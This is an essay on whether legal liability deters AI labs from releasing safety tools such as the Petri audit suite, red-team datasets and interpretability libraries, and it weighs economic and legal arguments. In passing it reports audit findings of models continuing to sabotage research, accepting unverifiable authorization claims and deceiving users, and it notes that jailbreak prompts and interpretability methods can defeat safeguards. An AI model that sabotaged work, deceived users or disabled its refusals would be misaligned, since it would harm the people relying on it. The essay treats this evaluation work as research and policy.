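# Will Liability Discourage AI Labs from Sharing Safety Evaluations and Tools?

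## What AI labs share and the legal terms this question needs

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before they sell access to a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Their testing tools include tasks with scoring code, prompts designed to make the model misbehave, and software for looking inside the network. Labs keep some of these tools private and give others away. Rival labs, universities and government institutes use the free ones to check their own models or somebody else's.

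Giving a tool away can carry legal risk. A stranger might use a published collection of attack prompts to do harm, and someone suing a lab might run the lab's own test against its product. If these risks worry a lab's lawyers enough, the lab may stop sharing, which would make everyone else's testing worse. Or the worry may be too small to matter compared with the lab's other reasons for sharing or withholding. Much depends on what the lab shares, with whom, and what liability it would have faced even without sharing.

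### What Anthropic gave away with Petri, and what it kept

In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, a free set of alignment tests that anyone can apply to any large language model, including a competitor's. Each test uses three models. An auditor model receives a "seed", a paragraph describing a scenario. It invents a user to fit the scenario, writes the background instructions and talks to the target, the model being tested. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy (flattery that nobody asked for) and awareness of being tested. Each score comes with a written justification that cites particular messages.

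Outsiders quickly adopted Petri. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the tool a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that Anthropic had handed Petri over entirely to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specializes in AI evaluation and now develops the tool. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any lab so that people across the industry would trust its results.

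Anthropic's main audits of its own models, however, use a larger, private suite with the same basic design as Petri. According to the April 2026 system card (the long report that accompanies a model's launch) for Claude Mythos Preview, the suite had about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Its auditor could connect the target to real, isolated computers, load copies of Anthropic's own code and start from real work sessions. The public Petri of that time had 181 scenarios and simulated every user and every tool. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the internal suite had grown to about 2,100 scenarios, about 12 times as many as the public version has now.

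In a footnote to the April system card, Anthropic says it limits what it shares to keep its scenarios from "leaking into the training data for future models", which could then recognize the test. Anthropic would have this reason even if it faced no legal risk, so the gap between the public and private suites is poor evidence of legal fear. Better evidence would be withholding that contamination does not explain. The case also does not fit neatly under what economists call selective revealing, where a firm releases some of its work and keeps back the parts that rivals would gain most from. A rival might well benefit from 2,100 good scenarios, but Anthropic did not give that as its motive.

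The public tool also gained an add-on called Dish with Petri 3.0. Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the real software that surrounds it in use. So Anthropic shared some of its progress on realism while holding back most of its scenarios.

### Three kinds of shared safety resource

A shared safety resource is an evaluation suite, a red-team dataset or an interpretability library that people outside the lab may use.

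An evaluation suite consists of tasks and scoring code that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Petri is one, and so is Meta's CyberSecEval, which measures, among other things, whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Inspect is strictly a framework that others use to write and run evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute made it open source in May 2024, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The institute also offers Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Petri now runs on Inspect too, so a change to one free tool can affect the users of another.

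A red-team dataset is a collection of inputs written to make a model misbehave, often with the model's replies. In 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from its models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples, in 2024. It asks people to accept its responsible use guidelines before they download the data. Microsoft's PyRIT falls between a dataset and a suite. It is a program that automatically sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies, which makes it useful to both testers and attackers.

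An interpretability library is software for examining the internal workings of a neural network. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program built circuit-tracer, which graphs the internal features that led a model to a particular word. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope fits this definition loosely, since it consists mainly of trained components called sparse autoencoders. These break the activity inside Google's open Gemma models into pieces that a person may be able to interpret.

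| Resource | Kind | Owner or maintainer | License | Version or release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Evaluation suite (framework) | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.287, October 31, 2026 |
| Petri | Evaluation suite | Meridian Labs, originally Anthropic | MIT | 3.0.9, by May 2026 |
| CyberSecEval | Evaluation suite | Meta | MIT | CyberSecEval 4, April 2025 |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | Red-team dataset | Anthropic | MIT | 2022 |
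| WildJailbreak | Red-team dataset | Allen Institute for AI | Open Data Commons Attribution | 2024 |
| PyRIT | Red-team software with prompts | Microsoft | MIT | First release, February 2024 |
| circuit-tracer | Interpretability library | Anthropic's fellows and Decode Research | MIT | First release, May 2025 |
| Gemma Scope | Interpretability library | Google DeepMind | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 |

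The MIT license is the most common license on the list. Inspect uses it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's package page *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), and so does Petri, according to the entry *Petri* in Jimmy Song's online directory of AI tools. This short license lets anyone use, change and resell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims all warranties and all liability on the author's part. The disclaimer is directed at people who take the software under the license, and a bystander whom someone else harms with the tool never agreed to it.

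Some of these releases are finished, while others are still being developed. Anthropic put the 2022 conversations online once, as a file. Inspect is closer to a software commons, meaning software that anyone may use, change and pass on, maintained by many contributors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists at least eleven numbered versions from October 2026 alone. Some of the changes concerned safety. Version 0.3.280, for example, changed the tool's Docker sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which a model under test runs commands, so that by default the model can no longer write to folders on the tester's own computer. A court could later examine each such decision, so a maintainer has more decisions to defend than someone who uploaded a file four years ago, although the file may contain more that a bad actor wants.

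### Running a test, publishing its results, releasing the test

People often use "sharing safety work" to cover three separate acts: running a test, publishing the results, and releasing the test itself for others to use. A lab can run a test without publishing the results, or publish the results without releasing the test.

In its September 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions and published the model's scores on several dozen dimensions, but it did not release the 2,100 scenarios. An outsider who doubts the scores therefore cannot rerun the audit. The published results included some unfavorable ones. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and was more likely to believe users who claimed an authorization it could not verify. Anthropic also listed seven blind spots in the audit, such as the shortage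 of tests in languages other than English.

Anthropic had done all three in January. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and compared recent models from several developers. Each model went through all 181 scenarios twice, once with each of two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts. Three judge models from three companies then scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic reported that xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more often than the other models did. The scenarios can be downloaded, so xAI or anyone else who can afford to run them can check that result.

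In the April system card, Anthropic used the private suite, which it had designed specifically for Claude, to report on its own models in detail, and the public Petri to compare them with other companies' models. One practical advantage of a released test is that it can provide several labs with a common yardstick, which a private test cannot.

AI labs commonly publish results without the tests behind them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some of the headline results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot access. It adds that similar practices are common at other frontier labs, and that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI and Google do on model comparisons and on whether a model had seen test answers in training.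 Outsiders cannot count how often labs run a test and publish nothing.

A lab can also do the opposite and release a test but leave others to run it. Meridian Labs tells Petri's users that the default audit takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model provider fees, and warns that a provider may block an account that generates too many harmful requests. So someone with a legal copy of the test may still lose access to the model for using it.

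Running a safety test, publishing its findings and releasing the test itself have different legal consequences. Running a test creates records, even if nobody outside the lab ever hears of them. Publishing the findings exposes them to customers, regulators and people with a grievance. Only releasing the test gives strangers a working tool. A law that makes one of these acts riskier may not affect the others, or may even encourage them, so the claim that "liability chills safety work" means little unless it specifies the act.

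### Sharing among a few

Public release means that anyone can download the resource. In closed sharing, a lab gives the resource, or information about it, to chosen recipients on agreed terms. Petri was first shared this way. At its launch, Anthropic said that the UK AI Security Institute had already been building tests on a pre-release version. Labs also share access to unreleased models, and the results of closed sharing can become public. Anthropic gave outside testers early snapshots of Mythos Preview and then published their findings in the model's system card, including an unfavorable one. The model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor to continue sabotaging research once someone had started the sabotage for it.

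The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-known standing arrangement for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in advanced AI. A typical vulnerability is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. A lab that finds one can warn the other members without making the method public. Independent academics receive this information only if a member publishes it.

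The largest labs have since moved toward cooperating on safety. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a September Bloomberg report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with its two main competitors for several weeks. Later that month, the three were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Common standards would probably need common tests, which would give the three a reason to share evaluation suites with each other even if they published none.

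This makes a chilling effect harder to measure. If public releases fell after a frightening lawsuit, labs might be sharing less, or they might be sharing just as much in private. A move to private sharing would make little difference to the organizations included in it, but a large one to everyone who relies on free tools, including the academics and small nonprofits that do much of the independent checking.

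### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by taking less care than the law requires. Suppose a lab releases a testing tool with a hole in its sandbox, and a model under test escapes through it and deletes a hospital's records. To hold the lab liable, the hospital would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care, took too little care, and caused the loss as a result.

The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable actor in the same position. Courts consider what others in the trade do, though common practice is not decisive. If most labs run a certain free test before launch, a lab that skipped it will have a harder time arguing that it behaved reasonably. A lab that gives away a good test may therefore help raise the standard for every lab, including itself.

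Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A demolition company whose explosives crack a neighbor's wall must pay for the damage even if it took every known precaution. Whether strict liability applies to software, and to free software in particular, varies by jurisdiction.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and it is unusually broad in American courts. Families have sued chatbot companies over conversations they blame for a child's death. In such cases, the families' lawyers can ask for the company's internal test scores on conversations about self-harm. An evidentiary privilege is a rule that keeps certain material, such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer, from being demanded or used in court.

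A disclosure rule is a law or binding commitment that requires a lab to publish or report safety information. Anthropic names two in its September system card: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Under the California act, a large developer must publish an account of how it assesses catastrophic risks. This duty covers procedures and results, so a lab can fulfil it without releasing any of its tests.

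A safe harbor limits liability or penalties for those who meet stated conditions. A well-known one in American copyright law protects websites that host users' uploads. A site does not owe damages for infringing material its users posted if it promptly removes the material when the owner complains and meets some further conditions. Lawmakers use these conditions to encourage conduct they want, so a safe harbor for shared safety tools would need to specify what a lab must do to qualify.

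One more term does most of the work in the question about sharing. The marginal legal cost of a release is the expected legal cost that it adds to what the lab would face if it kept the resource private:

marginal legal cost = expected legal cost with the release − expected legal cost without it

In a hypothetical case, a lab expects to pay $10 million in claims over the life of a model, whether or not it releases its evaluation suite. Releasing the suite adds a 1% chance of a $20 million claim from someone hurt by its misuse. The marginal legal cost of release is therefore 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. The $10 million gives the lab no reason to keep the suite private, because the lab expects to pay it either way. The marginal cost can also be negative, because outsiders who use the suite might find a fault in the model before it hurts anyone, which could save the lab more in claims than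 the release adds.

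## Why companies give software away, and which reasons hold for safety tools

An additional legal cost of $200,000 would stop some releases but not others, depending on what the lab hopes to gain by sharing the tool and what else it stands to lose. AI labs do not publish estimates of these gains and losses, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, which companies have given away for decades. IBM reportedly spent over $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001 alone, according to *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004).

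A company may give software away because it hopes to sell something that goes with it, or to get free improvements from outsiders. It may also want its engineers to learn from the people they work with, to impress customers and recruits, or to make its own design the standard. Most of the research on these motives predates today's AI labs, and none of the studies below looked at safety tools, so deciding which motives carry over takes some argument.

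### Selling something that goes with the free product

Lerner and Tirole argue that releasing code pays a company if the extra profit on complementary products is larger than the profit the code would have earned as a product. They compare this to giving away razors to sell blades. IBM, for example, gave half a million lines of Cloudscape, a small database program, to the nonprofit Apache Software Foundation, and hoped to sell consulting services around it. The temptation to release code is strongest for a company whose product trails the market leader, since it gives up little profit. Lerner and Tirole suggest that Netscape's 1998 release of its browser code may have been such a case.

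AI labs mainly sell access to models, so by this reasoning a free safety tool makes them money only if it leads people to buy more access. Petri leads to some sales, since whoever runs an audit has to pay for the models, but the user can choose a competitor's models. Gemma Scope may draw researchers to Google's Gemma models, but Google gives those models away. A red-team dataset would not obviously increase sales of anything.

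Good free tests might make businesses trust AI more and spend more on it, but that money would go to all labs, including those that shared nothing. Lerner and Tirole expect this kind of free-riding to limit what companies spend on open-source projects generally. Complementary sales are therefore the weakest motive for sharing any of the three kinds of safety resource, even though they explain much of what IBM did. However, a lab that gives away its safety tests usually loses no sales, because it was not selling them.

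### Getting outsiders to improve the tool

In 1994 Brian Behlendorf was running the server for *Wired* magazine's website on free software from the University of Illinois. He and other users wrote fixes, but the university's staff were slow to respond, so he and six other developers started collecting the fixes themselves. The result was the web server program Apache, which ran 55% of publicly observable web servers by September 1999. Lerner and Tirole (2000), who recount this history in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, observed that open-source programs had spread furthest among sophisticated users, who could put up with poor documentation and change the code themselves. Most people who use safety tools are researchers and engineers of this sort.

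Some evidence suggests that outside help improves software. In their 2004 paper, Lerner and Tirole describe a study by Jennifer Kuan that matched three open-source programs with three commercial ones of similar purpose and age. Developers fixed bugs significantly faster in the open-source program in two pairs, and at about the same rate in the third.

But outsiders include competitors. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, worked out when a company should reveal an invention that a rival can then use. In their model, two firms compete and one of them has made something worth δ to it if it stays secret. If the firm reveals it, a manufacturer can build an improved version and sell it to both firms. Four quantities determine whether revealing pays:

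- α is the intensity of competition, from 0 to 1. Each dollar that one firm gains from the innovation costs the other firm α dollars.
- γ is the generality of the innovation, also from 0 to 1. The rival gets γ times as much direct benefit from it as the inventor does.
- μ is the size of the manufacturer's improvement. The improved version is worth (1 + μ)δ to the inventor.
- c is what each firm pays to adopt the improved version.

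The model assumes that the manufacturer will bother only if both firms adopt. The rival adopts if the improvement is worth more to it than the cost of adopting:

γμ > c/δ

The inventor earns δ by keeping quiet. By revealing, it gets the improved version, but it loses something to a stronger rival and pays the adoption cost. It reveals if

(1 + μ)δ − αγ(1 + μ)δ − c > δ

Suppose an innovation is worth $1 million if kept secret, the manufacturer can double its value, adoption costs $250,000, and α and γ are both 0.5. An inventor that reveals it gets $2 million from the improved version, loses $500,000 to competition and pays $250,000 to adopt. That leaves $1.25 million, which is more than the innovation is worth in secret. If γ is 0.9, the competitive loss rises to $900,000 and the inventor is left with $850,000, so it should keep the secret. An innovation can also be too specialized for revealing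 to work. If γ is below 0.25 in this example, the rival will not adopt, and the manufacturer never builds the improved version.

Petri fits the model fairly well. Anthropic made the tool for its own use, and Meridian Labs now has the manufacturer's role. Meridian charges nothing, so a lab needs mostly staff time to adopt Petri. Anthropic built its private suite for Claude, so that suite is less general. Competitors would gain less from a copy, but outsiders would also have less reason to improve it.

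The right value for α is less clear. A rival lab with a better chatbot takes customers from Anthropic, but one with a better safety test probably takes few, and might even help Anthropic, since an accident at one lab could bring bad publicity and new rules for all of them. The model does not allow for a rival's gain to help the lab that shares. If it sometimes does, safety tools are easier to share than the model implies. Nonprofits have even less to lose. A study that Harhoff and colleagues cite found that 26% of the Australian libraries it surveyed had modified their computer catalogs, and those libraries freely shared their changes. They lost nothing by sharing because each served its own patrons. The Allen Institute for AI is in a similar position with WildJailbreak.

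Harhoff and colleagues left reputation, community norms and the cost of keeping secrets out of their model, so its estimate of the benefits of revealing is conservative. The model also leaves out the risks that a stranger will misuse the innovation or that a victim will sue, which may be the main drawbacks of sharing safety tools.

Interpretability libraries gain the most from outside improvements. People who study different models need the library to support those models, and they can add that support themselves. Evaluation suites also gain, because users can write new scenarios and find scoring errors. Red-team datasets gain the least. Other people may use them to build defenses that the lab can adopt, but few will send corrections to a finished file. Attack prompts also go out of date as labs train their models to resist them.

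### Learning by contributing

A company may also learn from working on shared software. Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, compared companies that paid employees to contribute to open-source software with similar companies that only used it. Because better-run companies may be more likely to contribute, he used matching and panel data methods, which follow the same companies over time. The companies that contributed got up to 100% more productive value from the open-source software they used.

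*Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the data further. Nagle started with records of technology use at more than 1,500 American companies between 2000 and 2009, and matched a subset of the companies with the Linux Foundation's records of who had contributed code to Linux. The benefit came mainly from employees who wrote code, and less from those who approved other people's code, who tended to be senior and have less left to learn. The size of the effect is uncertain. Nagle put the gain at 11% in a 2016 conference version of the study, and "up to 100%" is a maximum.

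The companies Nagle studied contributed to a project with no single owner, and their employees learned from the experts who responded to their code. This gives labs a reason to let their engineers work on tools such as Inspect. It is a weaker reason to publish a suite that a lab wrote alone, unless outsiders get involved. A lab that uploads a red-team dataset and does no further work on it will learn very little this way.

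### What companies said about their own reasons

Embedded Linux is a version of the Linux operating system that runs inside devices such as network equipment and industrial machines. Companies, many of them competitors, write most of its public code. In *Munich/MIT Survey*, Henkel and Tins (2004) asked developers how much code their employers gave away and why. They received 268 valid responses between November 2003 and March 2004. They recruited respondents through websites and mailing lists, so the sample was self-selected, and they warn that hobbyists are probably over-represented.

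*Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (Henkel, 2006) uses the survey to argue that companies manage the conflict between openness and secrecy by revealing selectively. On average, they gave away about half of their code and protected the rest. Some released code late or gave it only to paying customers. The survey asked what share of the code that would be useful to others the company had revealed. Software companies revealed 57.5% on average (39 answers), while makers of devices and components revealed 45.5% (86 answers), with a median of only 31.5%.

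| Reason for revealing code | Software companies that agree | Device and component makers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| The license requires it | 66% | 65% |
| Other developers fix bugs | 63% | 60% |
| To look like a good member of the community | 62% | 59% |
| Good code improves the company's technical reputation | 60% | 45% |
| The company's own design should quickly become the standard | 38% | 30% |
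| To spot possible employees among those who comment on the code | 20% | 12% |

The most common reason, that a license requires it, does not apply to most of the safety tools in the previous section. Linux uses the General Public License, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must also supply the source code on the same terms. The MIT license of Petri, Inspect and PyRIT has no such condition, so an AI lab can improve any of these tools without publishing its changes. However, Lerner and Tirole studied nearly 40,000 projects and found that those with less restrictive licenses tended to attract more contributors.

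Hiring came last in both groups, but the question was only about spotting recruits through their comments on the company's code. An AI lab is more likely to hope that researchers will want to work somewhere that lets them publish. There is better evidence that open-source work helps individuals. Lerner and Tirole report on a study of the Apache project with usable pay data for 147 contributors. Those who reached a high rank in the project earned 14% to 29% more, while the volume of their contributions made little difference. The study compared the same people over time, so the result does not simply reflect talented programmers earning more.

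That benefit goes to the employee. The lab also benefits if researchers join more readily, stay longer or accept less money because their work is public. But public work also shows competitors whom to poach. Interpretability libraries probably help most with recruiting, because they come from research that people want their names on. Outsiders may suspect that a lab designed its evaluation suite so that its own models would pass. Releasing a red-team dataset can make a lab look candid, but it also shows the public the model's worst replies.

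Many developers also think sharing is right. In the survey, more than 90% of developers at companies agreed that it was fair to give back to the community. If safety researchers feel the same way, they will push for release even when the business case is weak.

### Making one's own design the standard

A company that shares a design early may get others to build on it, and that design will suit the company's own products best. IBM was the first to develop a process for making chips with copper wiring instead of aluminum, and it initially kept the details secret. According to Harhoff and colleagues, it later shared more of them with competitors and equipment makers because it needed new machines for the process, and suppliers would develop them only if they could sell them to the whole industry. By then IBM had established its lead, so sharing was less risky.

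Harhoff and colleagues also considered the case where both firms have invented something similar and each wants the manufacturer to build on its own version. Under some conditions, both firms reveal their inventions because each fears getting stuck with a product designed for its rival, even though both would have earned more by keeping them secret. Labs with similar evaluation suites could be in this position, and a small legal risk might not stop either from sharing.

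Setting a standard is a fairly strong motive for sharing evaluation suites. A lab whose test becomes the standard influences what customers and governments look at, and it already knows how to run the test. Interpretability libraries can also set standards, for example in how people store and compare the features they find in a model, but a lab gains less from that. Datasets set standards when researchers adopt them as benchmarks, but labs can then train on them, and high scores soon mean little.

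A design may spread further if its owner gives up control of it. Meta developed PyTorch, the popular free software for building and training neural networks, and in September 2022 transferred it to a new foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The founding board included Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that the board would make decisions openly. Anyone could already use the code, so the transfer changed only who controlled it.

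In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) studied how the transfer affected contributions. They collected the public record of code changes by 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, and identified people's employers from email addresses and online profiles. They compared how often different groups contributed before and after the transfer, using people with no known company affiliation as one comparison group.

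Yue and Nagle estimate that the chance that a contributor from an outside company was active in a given month rose from about 11% to 15%. It rose from about 10% to 20% for contributors from chip manufacturers and fell slightly, from 12% to 11%, for those from other outside companies. They give the first two increases as about 26% and 47% because they divide by the later level rather than the earlier one. The overall increase was statistically significant in the six months before the announcement, when some companies already knew of the plan, but not after it. The increase for chip manufacturers was significant in both periods. There was no such increase in TensorFlow, Google's rival framework, so general excitement about AI after ChatGPT probably does not explain it.

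Yue and Nagle think chip manufacturers had feared what economists call hold-up. A manufacturer that spends months making PyTorch run well on its chips loses that investment if PyTorch drops support for them, and until 2022 Meta could have made that decision alone. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because the basic commands are unlikely to change much. Nvidia, which already had a strong position in PyTorch, contributed less after the transfer.

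The transfer barely increased overall participation. Meta's employees had made over 70% of all the code changes, and their participation fell sharply after the announcement, following a temporary rise.

Anthropic did something similar when it gave Petri to Meridian Labs. If the PyTorch result carries over, the companies most likely to respond are those that must invest in fitting Petri to their own systems, such as rival labs with unusual software around their models. An academic who only runs the standard audit would have used Petri anyway. The danger is that Anthropic, having given up control, may move its engineers to other work. If a lab contributes less only because it gave up control, someone counting contributions after a new liability law might mistake the drop for an effect of the law.

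### Reasons for withholding that are not legal

In the embedded Linux survey, 38% of device and component makers said that losing an advantage to competitors was a very important reason to keep code secret, and another 17% called it important. Only 13% said the same about the work of supporting released code. Among software companies, the most common concern was that customers who had paid for custom software wanted to keep it private.

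The survey provides little evidence about fear of lawsuits, because legal risk was not among the fixed answers in its results, though some respondents wrote it in. One said of their company's policy, "The spirit is willing, but the legal staff is weak." Another worried that a large competitor might use revealed code as a trigger for a patent suit, while a third thought publishing helped prevent such suits by proving that the company had the idea first.

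AI labs have become more guarded for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and now delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. The reported aim was to protect its competitive position. The restrictions applied to papers rather than tools, and DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

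The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI companies disclose, provides similar evidence. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed some of its questions and added companies between those years, so it is hard to say how much disclosure actually fell. It also mostly covers information about models, such as their training data, so a lab could score badly while giving away excellent safety tools.

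Anthropic's stated reason for limiting what it shares is leakage into training data. Ordinary open-source software does not have this problem. Web server software, for example, does not get worse when more people use it. Leakage does serious harm to evaluation suites. It does less harm to red-team datasets, which a lab may want other developers to train on, though the prompts then stop being useful as a test. It is not a problem for interpretability libraries, which contain no test questions.

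Red-team datasets carry the greatest risk of misuse because they contain prompts that get past safeguards, which anyone can reuse. That risk exists whether or not a victim can sue. Suites that test for dangerous abilities can carry the same risk if they contain realistic instructions or worked answers. An interpretability library carries less risk, but someone with an open model can use its methods to find and disable the features that make the model refuse harmful requests.

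Secrecy has a drawback here as well. Lerner and Tirole describe the computer scientist Ross Anderson's argument that hiding the source code of ordinary software makes flaws harder to find for both attackers and friendly testers. Under certain assumptions, open and closed systems should therefore be equally secure. Anderson did not test this with data. The argument also applies imperfectly to attack prompts, because a developer can often fix a software bug with a few lines of code, while a model that has learned to refuse one prompt may still answer a slightly different one.

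### The release condition

All of this fits into one inequality. A lab that cares only about its own interests releases a resource if

outside improvements + complementary sales + reputation and hiring + gain from setting the standard > preparation cost + profit lost to rivals + marginal legal cost

Each term is the expected difference, in dollars, between releasing the resource and keeping it private. Outside improvements include what the lab's engineers learn. Preparation cost includes cleaning up the code, removing personal data and, for a test, writing new questions to replace those that leak. Bad publicity from misuse reduces the reputation term. If the lab also cares about the harm itself, it should add that harm to the right-hand side, whether or not anyone could sue.

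The numbers below, in thousands of dollars, are invented and only illustrate how the condition works. For the suite and the dataset, the marginal legal cost is a 4% chance of a $20 million claim.

| | Evaluation suite | Red-team dataset | Interpretability library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside improvements | 500 | 150 | 900 |
| Complementary sales | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Reputation and hiring | 300 | 250 | 400 |
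| Gain from setting the standard | 400 | 100 | 150 |
| **Total gains** | **1,300** | **500** | **1,500** |
| Preparation cost | 300 | 250 | 400 |
| Profit lost to rivals | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| **Balance before legal cost** | **600** | **−100** | **800** |
| Marginal legal cost | 800 | 800 | 50 |
| **Final balance** | **−200: withhold** | **−900: withhold** | **750: release** |

Legal costs change the lab's decision only for the evaluation suite. Without them, the lab would gain $600,000 by releasing the suite, but the expected claim is larger than that gain. A law that protected the lab from such claims would lead it to release the suite. The law wouldn't change the other two decisions, because the lab would keep the dataset private even if nobody could sue, and it releases the library already.

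Whether the lab releases the suite also depends on the chance of the claim, which nobody knows well. The lab releases only if it puts that chance below the break-even point of 3%. With few or no past cases to go on, one lawyer might reasonably estimate 1% and another 4%, so the lab's decision could depend on which lawyer it asked.

The lab could also release only part of the suite. Suppose most of the legal risk comes from a few hundred prompts about weapons and hacking, and the lab removes them. If the gains then fell to $1 million, the combined preparation cost and lost profit to $600,000, and the marginal legal cost to $100,000, the lab would come out $300,000 ahead and would release the smaller suite. Someone counting releases would see no chilling effect, even though outsiders would have lost the tests for the most dangerous abilities.

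## Legal claims over a released tool or dataset

In the invented example above, the lab's decision depended on whether it faced a 1% or a 4% chance of a $20 million claim. In practice, that chance depends on who could bring a case over the released tool or dataset and what they would have to prove. For example, an injured person could sue because a tool failed to work, while a prosecutor could bring charges because a dataset contains something unlawful, even if it works as intended.

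### A hospital relies on a free test

Suppose a lab publishes a free evaluation suite that checks whether a model gives correct drug doses. A bug makes the scoring code ignore units, so a model that answers "50 milligrams" passes when the right answer is 50 micrograms. A hospital runs the suite on a model it bought from another company, sees a score of 98% and lets the model draft medication orders. The model makes the same unit error in a real order, a nurse follows it, and the patient suffers lasting damage.

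The patient's lawyers would start by suing the hospital, which clearly owed the patient a duty of care and has insurance, and probably the company that sold the model. They would add the lab if they doubted that the others could pay, or if the others blamed the test.

The patient's lawyers would first have to establish that the lab owed the patient a duty of care. Courts readily accept that people must avoid physically injuring others, but they are more cautious when the defendant only supplied information that somebody else relied on. But American courts sometimes hold inspectors liable. If an insurer offers to check a factory's machines and does it carelessly, an injured worker may be able to sue the insurer, even if the check was free. The patient's lawyers would compare the suite to such an inspection. The lab would answer that it never inspected anything and didn't know the hospital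 had downloaded the suite.

A California appeals court applied such a duty to a magazine publisher in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). A woman had slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval, and the court allowed her to sue the publisher even though it had neither made nor sold them. The magazine had vouched for those particular shoes, however, and the lab in the example has not vouched for any model. Much would depend on how the lab described its suite. Its defense would be stronger if a notice said the suite was for research and unsuitable for clinical decisions, and weaker if a blog post recommended the suite to hospitals.

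The patient's lawyers would then need to show that the lab was careless, which the bug alone does not prove. They would ask whether anyone had tested the scoring code and whether users had reported the problem. Open-source projects usually keep bug reports public, so if someone had described the unit error six months before the accident and nobody at the lab had replied, the lawyers could find the report with a web search.

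Causation is probably the hardest part of the case. The patient must show that the hospital would have rejected the model if the suite had worked. If the hospital had already signed a contract and announced a launch date, the bug may have changed nothing. The lab would also point out that another company built the faulty model, that the hospital chose to rely on a single test and that the nurse missed the mistake. Other people's carelessness does not automatically excuse the lab, since the test is meant to catch such errors, but a jury might well assign the lab a small share of the blame. In some American states the lab could still have to pay the full damages, because the patient can collect them from any one defendant, and the lab may be the richest.

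The lawyers could argue that the suite is a defective product, which would make the lab strictly liable, whether or not it was careless. American courts have disagreed for decades about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. An evaluation suite resembles both a book and software, since it contains questions and answers as well as code that produces a score.

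Recent chatbot cases have made lawyers more willing to treat AI software as a product. At an OpenSSL conference, Pusey (2025), in *What you ship might sue you*, warned developers about "upstream liability", meaning claims against people whose work ends up in someone else's product. The main example was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The defendant ran a commercial app and dealt directly with the boy, so the ruling gives much stronger support to a claim against the seller of the hospital's model than to one against the developer of a free test.

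### What an "as is" license can do

The lab's suite probably carries the MIT license, which includes an "as is" disclaimer. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell writes in *Killjoy Warranties* (2020) that nearly all open-source licenses have a similar disclaimer. Some are more explicit than the MIT license's. For example, PHUSE's *Liability with OS*, written for people who analyze clinical data, reproduces a disclaimer that rules out claims in contract, negligence and strict liability by name.

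If the hospital sued the lab to recover what it had to pay the patient, the lab would rely on the license terms and have a good chance of winning. Courts often enforce such terms between organizations, although many refuse to let them excuse gross negligence or deliberate harm.

The patient, however, never agreed to the license, and the hospital could not give away the patient's right to sue by accepting it. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from using a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The license may still help the lab indirectly, because the lab could argue that the hospital's reliance on the test was unreasonable if the hospital knew it came with no guarantees.

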